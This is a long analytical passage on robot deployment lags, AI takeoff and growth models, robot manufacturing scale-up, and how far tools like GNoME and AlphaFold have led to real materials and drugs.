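One case can't show how much lags vary. If lags for different kinds of robot commonly differ from one another by a factor of three, a single 13-year example is compatible with anything from about four years to 39. Other robots help to fill in the range:

| Robot | Early demonstration | Commercial use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | Electrolux prototype, 1996 | On sale in 2001 | 5 years |
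| Warehouse picking | Amazon's first picking contest, 2015 | Working in a German warehouse by early 2020 | 5 years |
| Driving in traffic | DARPA's mock town, 2007 | Public service in 2020 | 13 years |
| Folding towels | Berkeley's PR2 robot, 2010 | DYNA's commercial folding, by early 2026 | About 15 years |
| Humanoid helper | Honda's ASIMO, 2000 | Never went on sale | None |

For robots that handle objects, warehouse picking is a closer comparison than driving. The winner of Amazon's contest took ten of twelve requested items off a shelf in 20 minutes, and robots were doing similar work for a customer within five years. But a warehouse can send difficult items to a person, and picking is only one skill. Towel folding shows that a household skill can take much longer to develop, even when the first results look good. The PR2 folded all 50 towels in its main test but needed about 25 minutes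 for each.

People remember the successes, so the table leaves out most robots that never became products, and its average lag is probably too short. But nearly all of that lag came before today's foundation models, so future lags may be shorter. The cases support a lag of roughly 5 to 15 years between a convincing demonstration and a first unattended commercial service in a limited setting. Driving suggests that wide deployment then takes at least another decade, although a cheap robot that needs no permit could spread faster.

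Forecasters still have to decide which demonstration of a general-purpose robot is equivalent to DARPA's mock town. If it is Helix 2.5's chores in 30 unfamiliar homes, the first unattended household service would arrive between 2031 and 2041. If it is the PR2's towel folding in 2010, the 15 years have already passed.

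## How do growth and takeoff models treat the delay in automating physical work?

Besides looking at past machines, we can estimate the delay with an economic model in which AI takes over one task after another. Most people who built such models wanted to know how soon AI would automate cognitive work, and they treated physical work much more simply. Some counted robot control as cognitive work, so their models automate it along with everything else. Others assumed that capable robots already existed at the start. These models are therefore a poor guide to how long robots will take to become capable. They are more useful for estimating how much the economy can grow before capable robots arrive and how fast factories can build them.

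### A bottleneck in one equation

Suppose that output Y needs both cognitive work C and physical work P:

Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

When C and P are both 1, output is 1. If AI multiplies cognitive work by ten, output rises to 1.82, and a hundredfold increase raises it to 1.98. With unlimited cognitive work, the first term disappears and Y equals 2P. Output has then doubled, and it can grow further only as fast as P does.

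This equation is one case of what economists call a constant elasticity of substitution function:

Y = (0.5 C^ρ + 0.5 P^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ sets how easily one kind of work can stand in for the other. The first equation has ρ = −1. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution instead, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). When ρ is negative the two kinds of work are complements, and a shortage of either puts a ceiling on output. With P held at 1, the results are:

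| ρ | σ | Output when C = 10 | Output when C = 100 | Output with unlimited C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| −0.65 | 0.61 | 2.13 | 2.69 | 2.9 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.31 | 3.31 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.77 | 5.99 | 32 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | No limit |

Easier substitution makes a modest difference at first. With ten times as much cognitive work, moving from ρ = −1 to ρ = 0 raises output from 1.82 to 3.16. With unlimited cognitive work, the same change removes the ceiling on output. Economists who assume different values of ρ can therefore agree about the early effects of AI but disagree completely about a world with billions of AI workers.

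Workers can also move from cognitive to physical jobs. If half the workforce does cognitive work and AI frees all of them to do physical work, P doubles. The ceiling then doubles too, to 4 when ρ is −1 and to 8 when ρ is −0.5.

### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. Tasks count in proportion to what people earned doing them in 2020. The main input is effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, although anything from ten times to 100 million times seemed plausible. The model simulates spending, chips and algorithms, with AI doing more and more of the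 research. The median time from 20% to full automation was about three years, with one simulation in ten taking less than 0.8 years and one in ten taking more than 12.5.

Physical work matters in two places in the model. The first is the definition of a cognitive task. The full *Takeoff speeds report* counts as cognitive anything that a person could do remotely or that the human brain does. A plumber's cognitive tasks include taking in the sights and sounds of the problem, choosing a plan and "deciding what specific actions to take second by second". A robot's policy does the last of these, so fine control, the hardest problem in robot learning, counts as cognitive work, and the model assumes it is solved once somebody has done a large enough training run.

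The production functions in the technical *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* take capital, labour, effective compute, a level of automation and a general productivity term, but not robot data. Davidson lists the omission of data as a limitation that could make the transition slower or faster, and noted in 2023 that the supply of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years. The largest robot datasets have since grown much faster than that, though from a tiny base.

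Davidson's model also reserves a fixed share of tasks for machines and equipment, which neither people nor AI can replace. If AI automated all cognitive tasks and the world could run unlimited copies of it but had no additional machinery, Davidson's "wild guess" is that output would rise about sixfold. The full report puts the ceiling at about fourfold. Further growth depends on how quickly investment adds machines.

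Davidson prefers a ρ of −0.5 for the bottleneck between automated and unautomated tasks. At that value, automating half of all tasks would raise output between twofold and eightfold. Output would double as people moved to the other half, and a further fourfold gain would need unlimited AI labour, as in the worked example.

The model also has no delay between developing an AI system and using it. In the median results, world output is doubling every 0.7 years by the year before AI can automate all cognitive tasks. Davidson says these growth rates are probably too high. After allowing for slow deployment, data gathering and the time workers take to change jobs, Davidson expected the transition to take about 30% longer in general. That adjustment is a judgement about cognitive automation, and a separate lag for robots would add to it.

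### GATE and *AI 2027*

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is an interactive model that links investment in AI to automation and economic growth. It ranks every task in the economy from easiest to hardest, and AI automates them in that order as effective compute grows. In the default settings, AI can already do 10% of tasks. Automation resumes at roughly 10^30.6 effective FLOP and finishes at 10^36.5, so each tenfold increase in effective compute within that range adds about 15 percentage points to the share of tasks automated.

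GATE does not distinguish physical tasks from cognitive ones. It measures AI labour in "digital workers", which need only computing power, so automating a plumber's work in the model takes chips and electricity but no robot. Epoch AI says this omission is probably important, because AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world, and explains that there were no good measurements of the value of physical tasks or the costs of robotics. It also warns that leaving data out of the model could make the automation dates too early, especially for tasks that need a body or a physical experiment.

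A user of the model could add a lag manually by assuming that the physical tasks are the hardest third. Automating all of them would then take about 160 times as much effective compute (2.2 orders of magnitude) as automating the hardest cognitive task. If effective compute grew about threefold a year (half an order of magnitude), the pace Epoch AI used when setting this part of the model, the lag would be a little over four years. But no robot experiment supports ranking physical tasks this way, and the evidence suggests that robots lack data more than compute.

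Machinery also limits output less in GATE than in Davidson's model. GATE combines labour with machines as in the ρ = 0 row of the table, so more labour always raises output. With its default settings, a hundred times as much labour of every kind would raise output about twentyfold with no new machines, whereas Davidson's model caps the increase at four- to sixfold. The two models use similar values of ρ between labour tasks, −0.65 and −0.5, and most of this difference comes from how they treat machines.

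In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, AI first surpasses people at cognitive work and then designs robots, which companies build in converted car factories over the following year. The group set the length of that delay by judgement rather than deriving it from an equation. Its later AI Futures Model simulates the automation of AI research but not robots or factories, so it gives no estimate of the lag in physical automation.

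### Weak links

Economists who study automation often expect much slower growth, because the hardest task to automate limits the rest. They call such tasks weak links. In the model of Jones and Tonetti (2026), machines or people can do each task i:

Y_i = ψ_K,i K_i + ψ_L,i L_i

K_i and L_i are the machines and labour assigned to the task, and the ψ terms measure how productive each is at that task. A business switches to machines once they become productive enough relative to people. Total output combines all the tasks as complements.

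Jones and Tonetti estimate from US history that the productivity of machines at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from people to these faster-improving machines. When they run the model forward with AI automating both production and research, growth accelerates, but the acceleration is "remarkably slow".

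The lag in such a model depends on how far machines trail people at the hardest tasks and how quickly they catch up. For example, machines might have to become ten times as productive relative to people before they could take over a task. If the ratio of wages to machine prices stayed the same, that would take 78 years with relative productivity growing 3% a year, and nine years with it growing 30% a year. The historical rate comes from decades when machines could not learn new physical skills from data, so it may be a poor guide to robots that can.

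*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) traces the same conclusion to a 2017 model in which AI could in principle make growth explode, but sectors that are hard to improve hold growth back. *Hardware and software* (2024), published by the Brookings Institution, reaches the opposite conclusion. It divides production into physical action and the information that directs it, and finds that the information component grew faster in the United States between 1968 and 2019. It expects AI to automate production fully and speed up growth by an order of magnitude. Both sides calibrate their models to US history, but they disagree about whether any important task will remain that only people can do, and this can't be determined from historical data.

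*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what would keep people employed at physical tasks. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement come easily to people but are hard for machines. If computing power has an upper limit, people keep some physical work as long as automating it is expensive enough. If computing power can grow without limit, they keep it only if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any price. That condition is hard to meet, because human bodies are physical systems that already do the work. Laws, or customers who want a person, are more likely than technical impossibility to keep an essential task from ever being automated, but slowly falling costs would be enough to delay automation for decades.

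Of these models, only the one in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) treats data as the main driver of automation. In it, investment responds to how much data each task has. When tasks are complements, capital flows to the tasks with the least data until their data catch up, and automation eventually covers every task. When tasks can easily replace one another, the data-rich ones may keep attracting capital and producing more data, while automation stays confined to them.

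This changes what the worked example implies, since the complementarity that makes physical work a bottleneck also makes it profitable to collect physical data, because relieving the bottleneck becomes more valuable as cognitive work gets cheaper. This model would predict the rush to film factory workers and record household chores. The result describes where investment goes and where the economy ends up, but it doesn't show how many years that takes.

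### How fast could factories build robots?

Capable robots, once developed, still have to be manufactured. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. They assumed that ordinary engineers and managers would run the expansion, and did not account for robots that build robots. In their main scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027, and the last two columns give the annual production rate three years later.

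| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Clearly achievable by end of 2030 | Plausible or ambitious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | Not estimated | Not estimated |
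| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The recent doubling time for humanoid robot production is a weak basis for a forecast, because production started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Extending the trend would give about 75 million robots a year by 2031, which Denain and Rivière consider highly speculative.

They therefore looked at how sudden demand had affected other complex products:

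| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1-fold | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
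| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

Denain and Rivière treat speed-ups of 1.4 to 2.2 as the most comparable, excluding the highest and lowest cases in the table. Applying that range to humanoids for three years gives 10 to 30 million robots a year by the end of 2030. A market for machines that can replace manual workers could attract more money than any of these wars did, but a wartime government can order a car maker to build tanks.

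Their second method is based on what production physically requires, and it gives lower figures. The first requirement is new factories. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and a Chinese robot factory with unlimited money might take six to nine months. In most Western countries a new factory takes two years or more, although converting a car plant can take as little as six to ten months. Much of the first year after a surge in demand would therefore be spent building capacity.

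Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. About 40,000 people could build these plants and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them, so labour is not a serious obstacle. The floor space estimate is less certain because it is based on a factory owned by the humanoid maker Agility, which makes 150 to 500 robots a year but aims for 10,000. Denain and Rivière assumed that the factory would reach 60% of its target, which is 12 to 40 times its current output.

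The scarcest parts are high-precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The world makes about 3 million of the planetary type a year, and the humanoid in this study needs six:

3 million ÷ 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year

The same limit applies to another type of reducer: the world makes 2 million, and each robot needs four, so there are enough for 500,000 robots. These limits assume that robot makers get every reducer and nobody else gets any. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful, but torque sensors and certain screws would run short somewhere above a million humanoids a year. Reducers don't need the ultra-clean factories that chips do, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière think output could grow fourfold by 2030 on current plans and 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand.

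These estimates are for a fairly simple humanoid without very dexterous hands. A hand like the one on Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, and if most companies chose that design, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. At three times as many, the same supply of reducers would be enough for about 1.7 to 3.3 million humanoids instead of 5 to 10 million. Warehouse work may not need such hands, but the precise jobs that are now hardest for robots might. The production and capability forecasts are linked because a robot that can do more kinds of work may also be slower to mass-produce.

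### From AI managers to robots that build robots

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, examines what happens when AI rather than human engineers directs industrial expansion. Forethought calls its estimates rough and divides the process into three stages.

In the initial stage, AI directs human workers. Sensors or phones show an AI system what each worker is doing, and it gives advice, improves the process and coordinates large projects. Robots are unnecessary, so this can begin as soon as cognitive work is automated. Forethought estimates the gain by multiplying three factors:

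2 (better workers) × 3 (better-run firms) × 2 (more manual workers) ≈ 10

The first two come from the gap between average and top performers today. The third assumes that people who lose cognitive jobs take up manual ones. If P grew tenfold in the worked example while cognitive work was unlimited, output would rise twentyfold with no new robots. A tenfold gain looks optimistic, because the best firms also have better equipment and choose their staff, and advice through an earpiece provides neither. But even a twofold gain would matter, because it could arrive years before capable robots.

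In the next stage, robots take over physical work, including making robots, which creates a feedback loop because each generation of machines can build a larger generation. One of Forethought's two estimates of the initial doubling time uses US manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (Forethought's text prints "billions"). If factories devoted all their output to copying themselves, this capital would double in about two years. Running the factories day and night under better management might reduce that to a year or less.

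The other method asks how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 of work a year, and building it costs about $100,000:

$100,000 ÷ $240,000 a year ≈ 5 months

Forethought lengthens this estimate to one or two years because rapid expansion would need new factories. It then shortens the estimate because AI would replace the human planners and engineers whose pay is part of the cost. Wages would not stay at $40,000 once robots were plentiful, so the calculation describes the first doubling better than later ones.

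The main text settles on a doubling time of about a year, but the appendix concludes with "a few years". The difference matters because it carries through every later doubling. Forethought also expects robots to become cheaper as factories make more of them, which would shorten the doubling time. It found no trustworthy cost curve for robots and borrowed from other industries, where costs halve after output has doubled between one and five times. Under those assumptions, a thousandfold increase in robots would take:

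| Initial doubling time | No improvement | Halves every 5 doublings | Halves every 3 doublings | Halves every doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years | 7.5 years | 5.4 years | 2 years |
| 3 years | 30 years | 22.5 years | 16 years | 6 years |

Denain and Rivière's production figures seem to imply faster growth than this, although they leave out robots that build robots. To go from 16,000 humanoids a year to 10 million in five years, annual production must double every six or seven months. This is possible because a small industry can take over factories, parts and workers from larger ones. Forethought makes the same point about the transition, when companies would divert existing equipment to making robots. The rate at which robots can build more robots becomes the limit only after robot makers have taken up much of the capacity that car makers and other manufacturers can spare.

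Even 10 million humanoids a year is small beside a world labour force of 3.6 billion. Suppose half of those workers do physical work, and each robot replaces six of them, as in Forethought's payback calculation. The world would then need 300 million robots. Starting at 10 million a year, manufacturers would take about five years to make them if production doubled every year, and between nine and ten years if it doubled every three years. If each robot replaced only one worker, it would take about seven and a half years and 17 years, respectively. These estimates don't include replacements for robots that wear out.

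The last stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things, and robot numbers could double in days or weeks. The evidence for this comes from biology, where fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Forethought also extends the industrial cost curves across a billionfold increase in robots and gets doubling times from a few days to less than a second. Doubling in under a second is absurd for a physical object, which is a good reason not to trust the curves over such a range. The earlier stages don't depend on this one.

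### Would cheap thinking speed up the physical steps?

Suppose engineers need ten rounds of design to perfect a robot hand. Each round takes one month to design, two to build and one to test for wear, so the project takes 40 months. If AI makes the design step instantaneous, the project still takes 30 months. If AI also learns more from each test and needs only five rounds, it takes 15 months. Building several designs at once could save more time, but requires more equipment.

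People who expect a short delay think that AI would greatly reduce the number of rounds. Davidson estimates that unlimited AI, with no extra equipment, would make chip research about 100 times faster but raise total output only sixfold. If robot research responded similarly, AI could transform robots using existing laboratories. Forethought likewise thinks that AI might drive rapid technological progress before industry has expanded much. Abundant cognitive work could also solve the control problem in other ways, such as by speeding up robot training in simulation.

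The opposing view is that AI can't do much to speed up experiments, materials production, construction or regulation. For example, the US government urgently wanted synthetic rubber and paid for it, but building the industry from almost nothing still took four years. Forethought, though more optimistic, accepts part of this argument. It says that some technologies may not advance faster until there is more physical infrastructure for experiments. It also assumes that superhuman management would shorten the robot doubling time by only a factor of two to four, because factories are hard to build quickly.

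Factory construction times provide some evidence for each side. A car plant that takes eight months in Shanghai might take more than two years in the West, so the physical work can't account for most of the Western delay. Better planning could remove some of it, but permits, local suppliers and trained crews probably explain much of the rest, and planning alone doesn't change permit rules. Even at the Shanghai pace, a new factory takes eight months to start production.

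The models barely account for regulation. Davidson counts a task as automatable if organisations could adapt to AI within a year by making it a priority. He expects short delays in AI research and chip production because they don't deal with the public. That reasoning doesn't apply to a robot that lifts hospital patients. GATE leaves out rules that restrict the automation of particular occupations.

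The case for a large speed-up is strongest for software and design, where AI can do most of the work itself, and weakest for durability tests and construction. If fine control is mainly a software problem, capable robots could arrive soon after cognitive automation, with manufacturing causing most of the remaining delay. If fine control requires new robot hands, sensors and years of varied data, automated cognitive work would help at every step but would not eliminate the delay.

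### Which numbers use scaling evidence?

Only the parameters that describe computing rest directly on scaling trends, and those trends come from language and image models.

| Parameter | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress in GATE | Compute needed for the same result halves every 9–16 months | Measured trends in language and image models |
| Compute gap between partial and full automation | 10,000-fold (Davidson); nearly a millionfold (GATE) | Guess, with weak support from language models and, for Davidson, brain size |
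| Compute for full automation | 10^36 FLOP (Davidson); 10^36.5 (GATE) | Guess based on comparisons with brains and evolution |
| Substitution between tasks in GATE | ρ = −0.65 | Estimates for whole economies, not for AI and physical work |
| Output ceiling with existing machinery | 4- to 6-fold | "Wild guess" by Davidson |
| Productivity lead of machines | At least 3 percentage points a year | US history |
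| Gain from AI-directed workers | About 10-fold | Differences between workers and firms, plus judgement |
| Initial doubling time for robots | One to a few years | Manufacturing accounts, wages and robot prices |
| Fall in that doubling time | Halves every 1–5 doublings | Cost curves from other industries |
| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | 1.5–10 million | Factory times, parts supply and judgement |

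The evidence for the compute gap is only indirectly connected to robots, because it comes from two comparisons that don't involve a machine that handles objects. Davidson compared GPT-2 with GPT-3, which used about 300 times as much training compute, and guessed that crossing the gap might take two improvements of that size, which suggests a gap of about 100,000-fold. Comparing people's brains and IQ scores suggested only about a hundredfold. The best guess of 10,000-fold lies between the two.

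None of these numerical estimates uses a scaling curve fitted to robotics results. Adding one now would widen the range of estimates, because the two curves fitted to the EgoScale results give data requirements that differ about 12,000-fold.

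## How far do better scientific models lead to discoveries?

In several of these growth models, AI also speeds up research. Two specialised scientific models, AlphaFold for proteins and GNoME for crystals, have been public long enough to test this by checking whether their high scores led to practical use. Both made one step of research far easier. But by November 2026, the company founded to turn AlphaFold's success into medicines still had no drug in human trials, and two chemists who checked part of GNoME's list had found little evidence of any crystal that was new, realistic and useful.

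### What GNoME gained from more data

Google DeepMind built GNoME to find inorganic crystals that are stable, meaning that they won't break down into other compounds. The test compares energies:

E_d = E_crystal − E_rivals

E_rivals is the lowest energy that the same atoms could have in any mixture of other known compounds. If E_d is negative, the crystal is stable. Physicists can estimate these energies with density functional theory (DFT), an approximation to quantum mechanics, but each calculation takes a lot of computing.

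Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, describe a loop that made the search cheaper:

1. Software generates candidates, mostly by swapping atoms in known crystals.
2. GNoME predicts the energy of each candidate and discards the unpromising ones.
3. DFT calculates the energies of the rest.
4. The results join the training data, and the next round begins.

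The first models learned from about 69,000 materials. After six rounds, the average error in predicted energy had fallen from 21 to 11 thousandths of an electronvolt per atom. The share of selected candidates that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%. When GNoME had only a chemical formula, the share rose from under 3% to 33%. Raising the hit rate from 6% to 80% cuts the number of calculations needed to find one stable crystal from about 17 to fewer than two.

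GNoME's error fell as a power law as the training data grew, and Merchant and colleagues expected more data to keep helping. They point out that materials researchers, unlike developers of language models, can generate new training data for as long as they can pay for the computing. Like the Go program, GNoME has an advantage over robotics because a computer can check every answer. But GNoME's answers are checked with DFT, which is an approximation, unlike the exact rules of Go, so GNoME can become very good at reproducing DFT's errors.

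### Protein language models improve unevenly

A protein language model learns to predict the amino acids in a protein, much as a chatbot's model learns to predict words. Researchers disagree about whether making these models larger still helps. Serrano, Ciudad and Molina (2024), in *Are Protein Language Models Compute Optimal?*, found that increasing model size brought diminishing returns and that training loss plateaued. Their model with 35 million parameters predicted amino acids about as well as models with 15 billion and 100 billion. *A Comprehensive Review of Protein Language Models* (2025), however, cites studies in which loss kept following a power law and the models still looked undertrained, and concludes that further scaling could improve them substantially.

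Loss also doesn't directly measure what biologists want to know, such as whether a mutation will stop an enzyme from working. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) tested predictions of mutation effects from 14 versions of one model, each trained on the protein sequences available in a different year from 2011 to 2024. It measured the correlation between the models' rankings of mutated proteins and 213 sets of laboratory measurements, where 1 would mean a perfect ranking and 0 would mean no relation.

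Training on more sequences did not reliably help. The correlation fell between 2018 and 2021, although the training data had grown by a billion sequences, and the best version reached only 0.38. Laboratory measurements helped much more. When Spinner and colleagues also trained a simple predictor on measurements for 10% of the mutants in each set, the correlation was 0.52, and with 80% it was about 0.675. Those two figures are somewhat inflated, because mutations at the same position in a protein could appear in both the training and the test data. But extra measurements still helped when the training and test data shared no positions.

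For β-lactamase, a well-studied bacterial enzyme, the trend looks more like the one for language. The correlation rose from about 0.25 to over 0.6 as sequences accumulated. A predictor trained on a single laboratory experiment also scored about 0.6, which matched the result of roughly a decade of sequence collection. However, the training and test experiments covered nearly the same mutations, so the predictor's training data already included another measurement of most of the answers.

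Spinner and colleagues interpret the uneven results as a sign that the models have not yet run out of useful data. That is possible, but each version had only 120 million parameters and was trained once, so some of the variation could be due to chance. The study also varied only the data, so it doesn't resolve the dispute about model size. Most important for forecasts, a modest number of relevant measurements helped more than a huge increase in sequences, much as recordings of varied scenes helped robots more than additional hours of similar ones.

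### From 2.2 million crystals to useful materials

GNoME's headline result was 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with everything in earlier databases. When Merchant and colleagues also compared the new crystals with each other, 381,000 remained stable. Earlier databases had about 48,000 stable crystals. Later discoveries will remove some of the new crystals from the stable set, as GNoME did with at least 5,000 older entries.

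Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the stable crystals, about 0.2% of the list. This isn't a success rate, since nobody had tried to make most of the others. The matches show that GNoME can predict real crystals, but not that it helped anyone find one, because those laboratories worked without its predictions. Merchant and colleagues also recalculated some energies with a more accurate version of DFT, and 84% of the crystals with two or three elements stayed stable.

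In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, the experimental chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) searched the list for compounds that were credible, new and useful. They found "scant evidence" of any that met all three conditions.

Their main objection concerns atoms that are nearly interchangeable. Terbium and samarium, for example, form ions with the same charge and almost the same size, so in a real crystal they would normally be scattered at random over the same positions. DFT models the crystal at absolute zero, where heat doesn't mix the atoms, and gives each element its own positions. The result looks like a new, less symmetric crystal, but a laboratory would produce a familiar structure with the metals mixed. The more accurate energy calculation doesn't resolve this objection, because it also leaves out the mixing.

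Cheetham and Seshadri then picked ten entries at random and found that each matched a known structure. Ten is a small sample, and at 95% confidence up to 31% of the entries could still have new structures. But they also found a suspicious pattern across the whole database. Its four most common types of symmetry account for about 34% of the entries, and all four lack a centre of symmetry. Among known crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks one, and it covers about 1% of the crystals. About 11% of the database's entries also contain one of six radioactive elements, such as actinium or plutonium, so they are unlikely to be useful in practice.

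Usefulness is harder to judge from a database. Merchant and colleagues identified 528 promising lithium conductors, which could be used in solid-state batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri found the compositions of these compounds disappointing because they contain elements that usually make a compound stable over too narrow a range of voltages. They argue that a compound counts as a material only when someone shows that it is useful, and by that definition none of GNoME's reported compounds was a new material.

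This criticism applies to the claim of "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials" more than to the method. Cheetham and Seshadri call the approach sound and expect the list to contain some truly new compounds. They also note that most breakthroughs in materials have come from exploring compounds that chemists already knew, so a longer list of realistic compounds would be valuable even if the structures were familiar. *Energy-GNoME* (2024) used machine learning to search the list for candidate materials for batteries, solar cells and devices that turn heat into electricity. These candidates are also predictions that still need to be tested.

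Making the crystals is slow even with automation. According to *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025), a robotic laboratory named A-Lab made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. At that pace, one such laboratory would need about 300 years to attempt all 381,000 crystals.

### AlphaFold and the drugs that followed

AlphaFold's score was easier to trust than GNoME's because its predictions were checked against experimental measurements. In the 2020 round of the field's main contest, entrants predicted protein shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, and AlphaFold 2 came close to experimental accuracy on many of them. DeepMind then put its predictions in a free public database, where a biologist can now look up a good estimate of a protein's shape in minutes instead of measuring it. Hassabis and Jumper, who led the work, shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

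This benefit arrived quickly because researchers could use the prediction directly. Developing a medicine takes much more, and MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) describes the steps so far. AlphaFold 3 added predictions of how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including possible drugs. Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs within Google's parent company in 2021, and its drug design engine also estimates how tightly a molecule will bind to its target.

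The models' scores have kept rising. In February 2026, Isomorphic Labs reported that its engine was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a difficult test of how molecules fit into unfamiliar proteins. Its progress towards treating patients has been slower. That November, six years after the contest, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding, described positive preclinical results and said that its first drugs were heading towards trials.

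Drugs from other companies are further along, but no drug discovered or designed by AI had full approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

| Drug and developer | Use | What AI did | State in late 2026 | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib (Takeda) | Psoriasis | Helped to assess over 13,000 compounds | Under FDA review | Decision in mid-March 2027 |
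| Rentosertib (Insilico) | Lung scarring | Proposed both the protein to block and the molecule | Final-stage trial began in September 2026 | Main results in October 2029 |
| GB-0895 (Generate Biomedicines) | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody | Final-stage trials began in January 2026 | Main results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics) | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Identified the candidate | Failed to get past an early trial | None |

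Zasocitinib has the best clinical results but the weakest claim to be an AI discovery. In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) reports that it also cleared the skin completely in 35% of patients, compared with 14% for Sotyktu, an existing drug that blocks the same protein. But Nimbus, the company that discovered zasocitinib, combined machine learning with conventional physics simulation, and its head of research rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". The target was also already known, so the software had to help find a better molecule rather than a new explanation of the disease.

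Rentosertib is a better test of AI discovery, with much less evidence so far. In a trial of 71 patients over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. Insilico Medicine (2026) has now given the first patient a dose in what it calls the world's first phase 3 trial of a drug driven by generative AI. (GB-0895 started earlier, so the claim depends on what counts as generative AI.)

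The new trial also shows why testing is hard to speed up. Each of about 320 patients will take the drug or a placebo for a year, and the main results are due just over three years after the first dose. Better software might shorten the other two years, which are spent recruiting patients, staggering their treatment and analysing results. It can't shorten the year of treatment unless regulators accept an earlier measurement as proof that the drug works.

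### What happens after the prediction

A predicted molecule has to pass through several stages before a doctor can prescribe it. AIAIAI.FYI gives the FDA's figures for the size of each trial phase and the share of drugs that move on from it. The durations below are round numbers for a worked example that adds up to ten years. Real programmes vary, and drug development can take up to 15 years, according to Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*

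| Stage | Purpose | Years in the example | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Choose a target and a molecule | 2 | |
| Synthesis, laboratory and animal tests | Make the molecule, see whether it works in cells, and look for poisonous effects | 1 | |
| Phase 1 | Check safety and dose in 20 to 100 people | 1 | 70% |
| Phase 2 | Look for signs that it works in up to several hundred patients | 2 | 33% |
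| Phase 3 | Compare it with the alternative in 300 to 3,000 patients | 3 | 25–30% |
| Review and manufacture | Obtain approval and prepare to make it reliably in quantity | 1 | |

A new material doesn't need human trials unless it goes into the body, so it could reach users sooner than a drug. But chemists still have to make a pure sample, confirm its structure and measure the property they want. Engineers then have to show that the material lasts, and manufacturers have to make it by the tonne at a price customers will pay. A battery material can pass every laboratory test and still cost too much to make because it contains an expensive element.

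### Making one stage instant

Suppose AI makes the design stage in the example instantaneous. The whole process falls from ten years to eight. If a stage takes up a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the process as a whole speeds up by:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Design takes a fifth of the time, so f is 0.2. Making design ten times faster speeds up the whole process by a factor of 1.22, and making it infinitely fast raises that only to 1.25. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the first large improvement in the model's speed, and later ones hardly affect the finishing date.

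Eliminating the laboratory and animal tests too would cut the total to seven years. Halving the original ten years to five would require saving another two years in the human trials, review or manufacturing, where a model of molecules has the least direct influence.

### Raising the success rate

Better candidates could matter far more than faster ones, because most drugs fail. Taking the middle of the range for phase 3, the share of drugs that pass all three phases is:

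0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 ≈ 6.4%

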